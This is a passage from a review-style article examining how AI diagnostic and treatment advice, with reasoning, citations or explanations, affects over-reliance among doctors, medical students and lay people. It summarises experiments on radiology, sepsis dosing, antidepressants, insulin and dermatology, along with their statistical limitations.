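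In a second check, the researchers used all the cases and adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. Radiologists' odds of a right answer were about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the short answer, and 2.8 times as high as with the list. But the prompts may have produced wrong diagnoses for different patients, and some errors are much easier to spot than others. Adjusting for correctness doesn't remove that difference. The experiment is therefore good evidence that radiologists did better with the combination of step-by-step prompt, diagnosis and text, but weak evidence that reading the reasoning caused the improvement.

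To isolate the effect of a model's reasoning, researchers need to keep the diagnosis the same and add the reasoning separately. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*. Each doctor diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, first alone, then after seeing ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 model, and then after reading the model's reasoning. The doctors' diagnoses improved after they saw the list, but reading the reasoning brought no significant further improvement.

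When the correct diagnosis was missing from the list, doctors' answers usually stayed the same or got worse, and the reasoning did not change this. That result was partly almost inevitable, because Yu and colleagues counted an answer as improved only if it included the correct diagnosis, which the list did not contain. The study was also small, and the doctors had already answered twice before the third attempt, which may have made them reluctant to change again. Still, the study does not support the idea that reasoning helps doctors recover from a wrong list.

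### Lists of possible diagnoses

Lists of possible diagnoses did badly in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment. This is surprising because doctors learn to make differential diagnoses to avoid settling on one answer too early, and because a small study in Din and colleagues' review had suggested that seeing evidence both for and against a diagnosis helps.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. This may explain some of the errors, but in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, the right one was second. The way GPT-4 presented the alternatives may matter more. In the melanoma case, GPT-4's output listed the first diagnosis as the best fit and gave reasons why each of the other four was less likely. Those reasons added support for the first diagnosis, unlike a display that gives the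 evidence on both sides.

Another reason for caution about the 63–80% figure is that in some of those cases the radiologist would probably have made the same mistake without the AI, because doctors and AI systems work from the same misleading symptoms.

Physicians' diagnoses often match an AI system's list even when the physicians haven't seen it. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) asked 22 physicians to write up to three diagnoses for each of 16 vignettes. Half of the physicians saw a list of ten diagnoses from an AI system that predates today's language models. Among physicians with the list, 70.2% of diagnoses matched an entry on it, compared with 55.1% among those without it. When the correct diagnosis was missing from the list, 56% of diagnoses from physicians who saw it still matched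 an entry. Harada and colleagues estimated that the list raised the share of matches by about 15 percentage points in those cases too, so most of the matches would probably have happened without it.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had thirteen Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, an assistant based on GPT-4o followed the conversation and displayed a changing list of diagnoses with brief reasons. In the others, it ran in the background, hidden from the doctor. This let the researchers count, for comparison, how often doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant without seeing its suggestions.

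Doctors agreed with the assistant's wrong suggestions 38.8% of the time when the suggestions were hidden and 55.8% when they were visible. The 17-point difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, about 70% of the agreement with visible wrong suggestions would have happened anyway. The assistant helped overall, since doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it.

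The share of errors that doctors would make anyway depends on the cases, so the 38.8% can't simply be subtracted from Spitzer and colleagues' results. But if the share was similar in their study, the 30% agreement with wrong step-by-step diagnoses might include very little over-reliance, while much of the 63–80% agreement seen with lists would still need explaining.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

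A citation should be easier to check than a chain of reasoning, because the doctor can read the source and see whether it supports the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* with CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites medical texts.

CORA searches a collection of guidelines and textbooks for relevant passages. A language model judges whether they contain enough information to answer the question, and if not, it rewrites the search and tries again, up to three times in total. The ten most relevant passages then go to a second model, which is instructed to answer only from those passages and list the ones it used. As with written reasoning, that list may not reflect what determined the answer, because a model can choose an answer from what it learned in training and cite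 a passage on the same topic.

Forty-six physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, 17 of them after wrong advice from CORA. They adopted right advice (RAIR 64.3%) and resisted wrong advice (RSR 64.6%) about equally well.

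The results looked very different once the researchers separated the answers by whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA.

| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician first right, CORA wrong: kept own answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

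Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when no citation seemed to support it, but gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when one did. Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians had trouble telling a passage that proves an answer from one that is only on the same topic. For example, if the answer depends on whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, a passage showing only that the drug treats the patient's disease does not prove the answer.

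This happened under good conditions for checking. The physicians had to assess every passage before giving a final answer, and the system highlighted the relevant sentences. A doctor on a busy ward may never open the source. The researchers also hid the titles of the guidelines and textbooks, so a source's reputation couldn't influence the physicians. In practice, that reputation could make a weak citation more persuasive. Chanda and colleagues cite earlier research in which citations increased non-experts' trust in a language model's answers even when the citations were random.

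However, the two groups of decisions with wrong advice are small (23 and 25). The 95% confidence intervals for RSR are 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it. They don't overlap, so the difference is probably not due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

A more serious problem is that the researchers didn't randomly assign the supportive citations. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Someone who already found that answer convincing may have read the passage more generously and then switched to it, in which case the citation didn't cause the change. Instructions above every rating told participants to judge the passage separately from the answer, but people can't always do this. The experiment also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations. It therefore shows that apparent support is correlated with over-reliance, but doesn't measure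 how much over-reliance citations cause.

Relying on the citations was also sensible on average. When most of the physicians who rated a question saw support in at least one citation, CORA's answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they saw none. This makes a supportive citation especially hard to resist in the few cases where it misleads. In 144 of the decisions in the table, a citation seemed supportive and either CORA or the physician was right. Switching to CORA's answer every time would have given 121 right answers, while the physicians ended up with 101. By Guo and colleagues' standard, the physicians deferred too little, even though they abandoned most of their right answers when CORA was wrong.

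### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

In the studies so far, the models themselves produced most of the wrong answers, but a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, used deliberate errors. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice for three of the vignettes.

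Physicians could choose whether to use the advice, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician. Assessors who didn't know each physician's group scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

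The 14-point difference is an average over all six vignettes, but only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the flawed ones was about 28 points. Part of that difference comes from the comparison group getting correct advice for the same patients. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated the benefit of correct advice from the harm of wrong advice. The trial also didn't vary the explanations, so it can't show whether ChatGPT's reasons made the errors more convincing than a diagnosis alone would have been.

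Wrong advice still misled physicians who had taken the course, but the trial can't show whether the training helped because every participant had received it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another trial, has the same limitation because all 60 participants had AI training.

### Results from older models

Newer models have since replaced all the models used in these experiments. Spitzer and colleagues ran their study in late 2025 with a version of GPT-4 from February 2024. Chanda and colleagues used Llama-4 Scout with their physicians because a hospital could run it on its own computers. Even the simulated consultations that Cusacovich and colleagues reported in September 2026 used GPT-4o.

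Chanda and colleagues also tested CORA with GPT-5, though without physicians. On case reports published after the models' training ended, it gave the right diagnosis 80.5% of the time, compared with 62.2% for Llama 4. Replacing Llama 4 with GPT-5 would therefore prevent many wrong answers, but it could also make the remaining errors harder to catch, because doctors would see fewer mistakes and have more reason to trust the next answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that lists of diagnoses may become more suitable as models improve, since radiologists' readiness to follow the first entry does less harm when that entry is usually right.

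Trials with newer models have begun. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 AI-trained physicians, and its registry entry, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, lists ChatGPT-5.1 as an example of the models concerned. The trial tests warning signals and does not test whether written reasons or citations make a newer model's mistakes easier to catch.

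## Explanations attached to treatment recommendations

A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia may discover the mistake when a later scan shows a clot, but one who accepts a wrong dose may never discover it. If a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, receives too much fluid and dies, the doctor may not be able to tell whether the fluid caused the death. Patients with sepsis also die after excellent care, and nobody can observe what would have happened with less fluid.

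Treatment decisions often have several reasonable answers. Doctors raise a septic patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Both doses can take any value within a range, and a doctor can give some fluid now, watch the patient for an hour and then decide about the rest. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave American critical care physicians complicated sepsis cases with 14 to 16 possible plans each. As a group, the physicians who decided without AI chose an average of 7.7 different plans per case.

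Doctors seem to welcome AI more when a decision leaves room for their own judgment. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians were more comfortable with AI advice on how much fluid to give than on standard decisions, such as giving fluids and vasopressors for low blood pressure. But advice about the amount is also harder to prove wrong.

### How researchers decide that treatment advice is wrong

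Some researchers ask experts to rate every option before the experiment starts. For the 2026 sepsis experiment, five specialists rated 88 plans from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). They disagreed enough on 28 plans to need a discussion before settling on a score. Other researchers count only extreme doses as wrong. Most doctors would agree that those doses are wrong, but this method misses subtler errors. For a drug such as insulin, researchers can also measure how far a doctor's dose is from one chosen by an expert panel.

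All these methods measure agreement with experts, which is a problem when the AI is supposed to improve on what experts do. The AI Clinician, a research system, learned from the records of past intensive care patients which doses of fluid and vasopressor were associated with survival. It sometimes recommends a vasopressor where most doctors would start with fluid. One clinician objected that "we never jump straight to vasopressors". Some evidence suggests, however, that early vasopressors can help. An expert panel might mark such advice as wrong even if it would save lives.

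Doctors may not be able to judge from an explanation whether a treatment recommendation is right. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor for patients described on a computer. Several commented that the factors in the AI's explanations did not seem physiologically plausible. That could mean the model was wrong, or that it had found a pattern doctors don't know about.

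The same experiment measured only how far the AI's advice moved doctors' doses. Doctors who saw the AI's dose prescribed fluid rates that differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those of doctors who had no advice. The difference was about the same (85 ml an hour) when the AI also listed the most influential factors, and doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict how closely they followed the advice. Because the experiment did not assess whether the advice was right, it can't show whether the explanations affected over-reliance.

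### Wrong advice on antidepressants

Choosing an antidepressant often involves trial and error, and several drugs may suit the same patient. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked five experts to rate 24 antidepressants as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice for each of five invented patients. Then 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, chose a drug in 17 scenarios, five of them without advice. In the other 12, they saw a ranked list of five drugs, supposedly from an AI model. The researchers had put a poor choice at the top of a third of these lists.

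The advice came with one of four displays. The first had no explanation, and the second had an empty one, with only the statement that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. The third listed four features of the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the model. The fourth gave prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. Without advice, clinicians scored 0.357 on average.

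| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Across all the displays, wrong advice lowered clinicians' scores to 0.299, while right advice raised them only to 0.384, a gain that could be due to chance. Clinicians would have scored 0.667 if they had always followed the AI's first choice.

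Clinicians scored lowest when wrong advice came with patient features, and only with this display was their score clearly lower than with no advice. However, the difference between 0.262 with features and 0.298 with no explanation could easily be chance. The experiment is good evidence that listing features did not protect clinicians from wrong advice, but weak evidence that it made them more likely to follow it. The other four drugs the system listed were all reasonable, so a clinician who distrusted the first could pick another. A system whose whole list was wrong might do more harm.

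### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

An experiment at Imperial College London came closer to real ward conditions. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes where the physicians looked, and *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes what they decided. The 38 physicians entered a room with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. They examined six simulated patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour. A large screen then displayed the AI's recommended doses with four explanations, and the physicians could change their prescriptions.

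The researchers had written everything on the screen themselves, without using a model. The explanations gave the predicted effect on the patient's risk of death, the advantage of the recommended doses over alternatives, the five most important inputs, and the three past cases that had supposedly influenced the model most. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which gave far too much or too little of a drug. One unsafe recommendation sharply increased the vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high and whose heart valves were infected and leaking.

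Festor and colleagues asked physicians whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and let about 13 of 76 go ahead. The researchers also report 92%, which includes physicians who didn't stop the advice but asked for a second opinion. A senior colleague would probably have stopped the unsafe advice, but the experiment didn't test that.

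Physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Some of this may be under-reliance, but "safe" meant only that the doses weren't dangerous, and a physician could reasonably prefer different ones. The 83% is probably higher than the share of real errors physicians would catch, because the researchers chose extreme doses and real mistakes would often be harder to notice.

Eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 of the physicians. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the increase came from looking at the recommended doses. Their eyes settled on each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. They also did not clearly look back more at the chart, monitor or patient when the advice was unsafe. So the physicians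 noticed that something was wrong, which the mammogram readers in the Nottingham eye-tracking experiment often did not, but they showed no sign of using the explanations to work out what it was.

Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that 19 physicians were too few to detect a modest difference. More fundamentally, each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe. Physicians who studied them more closely would have found no new evidence of an error, so looking elsewhere may have been sensible. Every physician also saw the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether people would have stopped more or fewer unsafe doses without them.

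Asking for help may have protected patients more. Physicians wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, 57% after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice. But a colleague can also make things worse. When the nurse followed a script to try to talk physicians out of their decisions about unsafe advice, two switched from stopping it to accepting it.

### Insulin doses with faulty explanations

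*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The system lists the ten factors that most affected each dose, including pairs of factors that matter in combination. Doctors helped refine the explanation method by identifying results that contradicted medical knowledge, such as a fall in blood sugar counting as a reason to give more insulin.

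Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with that dose and its explanation. The rounds were at least a week apart. A panel of three specialists had set a reference dose for each case.

| | Alone | AI dose | AI dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the panel's dose | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |
| Average confidence, out of 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

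Clinicians came closer to the panel's doses with the explained advice than they had alone, but the improvement from adding the explanation could be due to chance. The explanation round always came last, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The model had also learned from doses set by experts, so clinicians who moved towards its recommendation would usually move towards the panel's dose too. The study did not test whether patients' blood sugar would have been better controlled.

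For another ten cases, He and colleagues kept the AI's dose but scrambled the explanation by pairing factors with the effects of other factors. A high blood sugar reading might then appear as a reason to lower the dose. Specialists checked that none of the scrambled reasons could be true even in a rare patient, and the clinicians did not know about the change. The explanations helped less and in some cases did harm, especially for the less experienced clinicians.

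This shows that the content of an explanation can matter, but it is hard to tell how. The researchers combined dose accuracy and the clinician's confidence into one benefit score. A clinician who noticed that the reasons were nonsense and became less confident could therefore score lower without choosing a worse dose. With eight clinicians and ten cases, a few unusual decisions could also have affected the result.

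The study also paired bad reasons with the AI's ordinary doses, which were generally close to what experts would choose, so it mainly tested whether bad reasons undermine good advice. To find out whether explanations protect patients from the more usual danger, the AI's mistakes, it would have needed to include wrong doses with the explanations the system would actually have produced for them.

### Accepting part of a recommendation

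A doctor can follow the AI's advice about fluid and ignore its advice about the vasopressor, or choose a dose halfway between the AI's and their own. Measures such as RAIR and RSR don't capture this partial reliance, because they count only whether the user switched to the AI's answer.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues observed this behaviour by asking 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while making treatment decisions for four sepsis patients from hospital records. The clinicians had no AI advice for the first patient. For the others, they saw recommendations from a version of the AI Clinician, first as plain text, then with a chart of influential factors, and finally with a chart comparing five treatments. The researchers chose cases where the AI disagreed with common practice.

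Twelve of the clinicians adopted some parts of the advice and changed or postponed others, which the researchers called negotiating. Seven ignored it throughout, three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two always accepted at least part. One of the twelve who negotiated agreed that a patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to give fluid first and wait a couple of hours. Another was happy to let the AI suggest the exact amount of fluid once they agreed that the patient needed some.

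Clinicians rated the advice as more useful when it came with the chart of influential factors, but they chose the same overall treatment as the AI about 42% of the time whichever display they saw, compared with 33% without advice. The chart showed why the AI had grouped a patient with certain past patients, but not why it recommended a particular treatment for that group. One clinician asked why low blood urea would favour fluids over vasopressors, found no answer, and rejected the advice. This kind of explanation gives clinicians little help in deciding which part of a recommendation to keep.

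Eleven of the clinicians said they would want to examine the patient further, for example with an ultrasound scan or by raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid was likely to help. These checks take longer than reading a chart, but they provide evidence the AI doesn't have.

Researchers can measure partial acceptance of a dose by calculating how far the doctor moves towards the advice:

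influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (AI's dose − first dose)

If a doctor first chooses 100 ml of fluid an hour, the AI recommends 500 and the doctor settles on 200, the doctor has moved 100 ml across a gap of 400 ml, so the AI's influence is 25%. If the best rate was 300, the doctor's error has fallen from 200 ml to 100, even though the AI's advice was 200 ml too high. If the best rate was 100, the doctor's first choice was correct and the change introduced an error of 100 ml. A study that recorded only whether the doctor accepted the AI's dose would count both cases as rejections.

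In the simulated intensive care unit, physicians stopped most of the unsafe recommendations but were still influenced by them. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in influence between safe and unsafe advice. Because the unsafe vasopressor doses were much further from physicians' first choices, the average change in dose was larger after unsafe advice (0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute) than after safe advice (0.01). By comparison, physicians' first doses had typically differed from the group average by 0.04. The physicians who changed their doses most tended to ask for a second opinion, which might have limited the harm.

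Partly accepting a poor recommendation can also lead to a better decision than following it fully. In the 2026 sepsis experiment, 228 physicians made decisions with one of three kinds of advice. One group saw a single recommended plan, with a note that it had the lowest death rate among similar past patients. These physicians chose a plan with the panel's highest rating 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI. Physicians without advice did so 47.1% of the time, so the advice may have helped, but that difference could be due to chance.

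Sivaraman and colleagues then looked at plans one step away from the recommendation, such as the same fluid with a different vasopressor decision. When the advice was poor, physicians who saw it chose these neighbouring plans 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% for physicians without advice. When the advice was good, they chose them 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% for physicians without it. This suggests that they adjusted the advice selectively. A few wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

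But physicians also chose the AI's exact plan more often when they could see it (26.8% of the time, up from 8.0%), and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. Some physicians over-relied on a recommendation that others improved on. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and it covers only six cases. In those cases, a better plan was often one step from the AI's poor one. A small adjustment would not have been enough if the AI's recommendation had been far from any good treatment.

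## Expertise and who is most easily misled

In the 2026 sepsis experiment, some physicians copied a poor plan exactly while others improved on it, perhaps because they differed in knowledge. Patients usually know much less than doctors, yet many now ask AI tools about a rash or a mole. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared how lay people, medical students and primary care physicians used AI advice on photographs of skin. *Nature Medicine* published a later version in August 2026.

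### Four displays for lay people and physicians

In the first experiment, 623 participants without medical training learned a checklist for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, that included asymmetry, irregular borders and mixed colours. They then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was always right on ten and wrong on two. In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, which showed a much wider range of skin conditions. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

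The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four displays. One group saw only a prediction and a confidence score. The other groups saw the prediction with a heatmap, three similar photographs or a short written explanation. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can analyse images, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it each diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to list only reasons. They acknowledge that these instructions may have made the text sound more confident.

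Half of the participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, and half saw it straight away. The table shows the change in the first group's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the advice. Physicians' accuracy is based only on the first diagnosis they typed.

| Display | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Lay people, all cases | Physicians, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
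| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 |

Lay people's average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI's help. Nearly all of the improvement was on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points. On melanomas it rose by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. The AI therefore reduced false alarms but did not measurably help people recognise cancer.

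Written explanations produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. Neither the extra gain nor the extra loss over prediction-only advice was statistically clear on its own, but the gap between gain and loss was clearly wider (34.5 points, compared with 23.2). Lay people therefore seem to have followed the AI more without getting better at telling when it was right. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's university department, gives similar figures for lay people from the published version, a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21%.

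Compared with a prediction alone, adding a written explanation raised lay people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. If those figures held for other AI systems, written explanations would raise lay people's overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ 11.3). A skin-checking app could easily meet that threshold, but its explanations could still mislead more of the people whose moles it misread than its predictions alone would.

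Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people gained about 9 points more from written explanations than from similar photographs, and about 11 points more than from heatmaps. So a poor text could still persuade them. In one case, the AI mistook an atypical mole for melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that the mole's two halves didn't match. Participants had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign, so they knew enough to find this convincing. But they probably couldn't tell that it didn't rule out an atypical mole, which can also be asymmetrical.

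### Why the physicians' accuracy barely fell

Physicians gained most from prediction-only advice and least from written explanations, although the 8.1-point difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that experienced physicians resist wrong advice. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article about the study, Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion.

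That may be true, but the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Their first diagnosis, before they saw the advice, was right only 11.5% of the time. About 76 of them answered first, and each saw two or three wrong predictions. If they were also right 11.5% of the time on those photographs, they had only about 22 right answers to lose (76 × 2.5 × 0.115), spread over four displays. Lay people with written explanations lost 21.1 percentage points from a starting accuracy of about 70%, or roughly 30% of their right answers. A 30% loss among the physicians would have been only about 3.5 percentage points, which could easily go undetected in an experiment of this size.

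Accuracy also doesn't change when a physician switches from one wrong diagnosis to another. Suppose a patient has Lyme disease, the physician first types "ringworm", and the AI suggests eczema. If the physician switches to eczema, they have followed wrong advice, but both answers are wrong.

The physicians also ignored a lot of good advice. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, while the AI was right about 79% of the time. About 60% of their lists of three included the correct diagnosis, often in second or third place. The physicians may have resisted wrong predictions partly because they were reluctant to put any AI prediction first.

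Written explanations may still have helped physicians judge their own answers. With them, more confident physicians also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.494, compared with 0.084 without AI). However, nearly everyone was wrong most of the time without AI, so accuracy varied little, which could explain the weaker correlation.

### Medical students and weak performers

Lay people and physicians did different tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

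The researchers called participants "deferential" if their final answer was wrong on every photograph where the AI was wrong. After adjustment for age, experience and other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, and 7.3 points higher among people who knew less about skin disease.

This is a better comparison, but the measure doesn't separate deference from lack of knowledge. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get two difficult photographs wrong 78% of the time (0.885²), and would count as deferential. A student who ignored the AI and was right 8% of the time would count as deferential 85% of the time (0.92²). A small difference in knowledge could therefore produce a gap about as large as the one the researchers found, even if nobody had looked at the advice. Differences in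 knowledge are a less likely explanation for the students' greater reliance when the AI was right, because following right advice doesn't require knowing the correct diagnosis.

The same measure also complicates the finding that people who did badly on their own deferred most. Before seeing the advice, deferential lay people were right 65.8% of the time and the others 72.5%. Among physicians, the gap was 19.4 points after adjustment. But a lay person who correctly judges a photograph that the AI gets wrong, and then keeps that answer, counts as non-deferential. That one answer also adds 8.3 points (one in 12) to their initial accuracy, which is more than the gap between the two groups of lay people.

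However, some lay people clearly did defer to the AI. The averages imply that about 40% of them counted as deferential. If everyone had ignored the AI and been right 69.7% of the time, only about 9% (0.303²) would have got both of the photographs that the AI got wrong wrong themselves. Without deference, so large a difference would be possible only if those two photographs were unusually hard.

Deferring also helped these people. Their accuracy rose by 9.3 points with the AI, compared with 3.8 for the other lay people, and the two groups ended up almost equally accurate. But they also risk deferring to a less accurate tool.

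Deferential physicians also scored lower on a test of three short puzzles in which the intuitive answer is wrong. In one, a patch of mould doubles daily and covers a whole loaf of bread on day 40, and the physician has to say when it covered half. The answer is day 39, though many people say day 20. Accepting a plausible AI diagnosis without checking it might reflect a similar habit, but the evidence is only a correlation, and the measure of deference was imperfect.

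### Seeing the AI's answer first

People who saw the AI's advice straight away gave more accurate first answers than people working alone, by 5.4 points for lay people and 22.6 for physicians. So that everyone answered twice, those who had seen the advice then reconsidered with it hidden. Their accuracy changed by 0.2 points among lay people and 2.3 among physicians, and both changes could be due to chance. After both answers, accuracy was about the same whether people had seen the advice before or after their first answer.

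The order seems to have affected deference more. Among lay people, the deferential share averaged 8.4 points higher when the AI came first. The difference wasn't statistically clear for any one display, but after adjustment it was between 7 and 10 points for all four. That consistency would be surprising if order had no effect.

Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, in the group with written explanations. In the Columbia article, Xu says that explanations shown first "produced particularly strong deference" among physicians. But each combination of display and order had only about 19 physicians, so a 19-point increase amounts to three or four people. After adjustment, the increase was 12.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4.4-point decrease to a 28.6-point increase.

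Xu and colleagues originally wrote in their abstract that showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. In the published abstract, reproduced in Stanford University's *All Publications*, they write more cautiously that this order may lead to stronger anchoring. If the effect is real, it would fit their explanation of how physicians catch errors, because a physician who reads a persuasive argument first has no diagnosis of their own to compare it with.

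### Specialists who followed wrong advice

Other experiments suggest that expertise only partly protects against automation bias. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, even the most experienced radiologists did much worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Everyone diagnosed eight X-rays with advice that was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

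Radiologists and other physicians were both much less accurate when the advice was wrong. On the two cases with wrong advice, 27.5% of the radiologists got both wrong and 28.3% got both right, compared with 41.7% and 17.3% of the other physicians. That works out to about 50% of these cases correct for the radiologists and about 38% for the other physicians, so a hospital could not count on even the radiologists to catch every error.

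Radiologists also lowered their ratings of wrong advice more than twice as much as the other physicians did, so they often noticed a problem. Both groups were less confident in diagnoses that turned out to be wrong. As with the unsafe doses in the simulated intensive care unit, people could doubt advice and still be influenced by it.

Radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI system, but the supposed source made no clear difference to anyone's accuracy. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a more general tendency to accept advice.

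Gaube and colleagues call physicians who got both cases wrong "susceptible", and found that none of the traits they measured predicted which physicians would be, possibly because the label mostly reflects luck. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of getting each case right, 25% would get both wrong and 25% would get both right, close to the actual 27.5% and 28.3%. Two cases are too few to show whether some radiologists are consistently easier to mislead than others.

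Wrong advice was especially convincing on some X-rays. Two of them had problems in places that doctors often overlook, behind the heart and at the very top of the lungs, and accuracy on these depended heavily on whether the advice was right. This suggests that doctors are easiest to mislead where they already tend to miss things, so how easily an expert is fooled could vary from one image to the next.

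The experiment is good evidence that specialists make many mistakes when they receive wrong advice. It had no group without advice, so it can't show how many of those mistakes physicians would have made anyway. It also didn't compare different explanations, so it can't show whether attaching a reason to the advice makes mistakes more or less likely.

### Ten seconds per image

Experts may also check less when they are in a hurry. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. More than half had over 15 years' experience. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate, example images explaining the model's reasoning and an overlay of the cells it had detected. Each time, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The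 AI was a working model, accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

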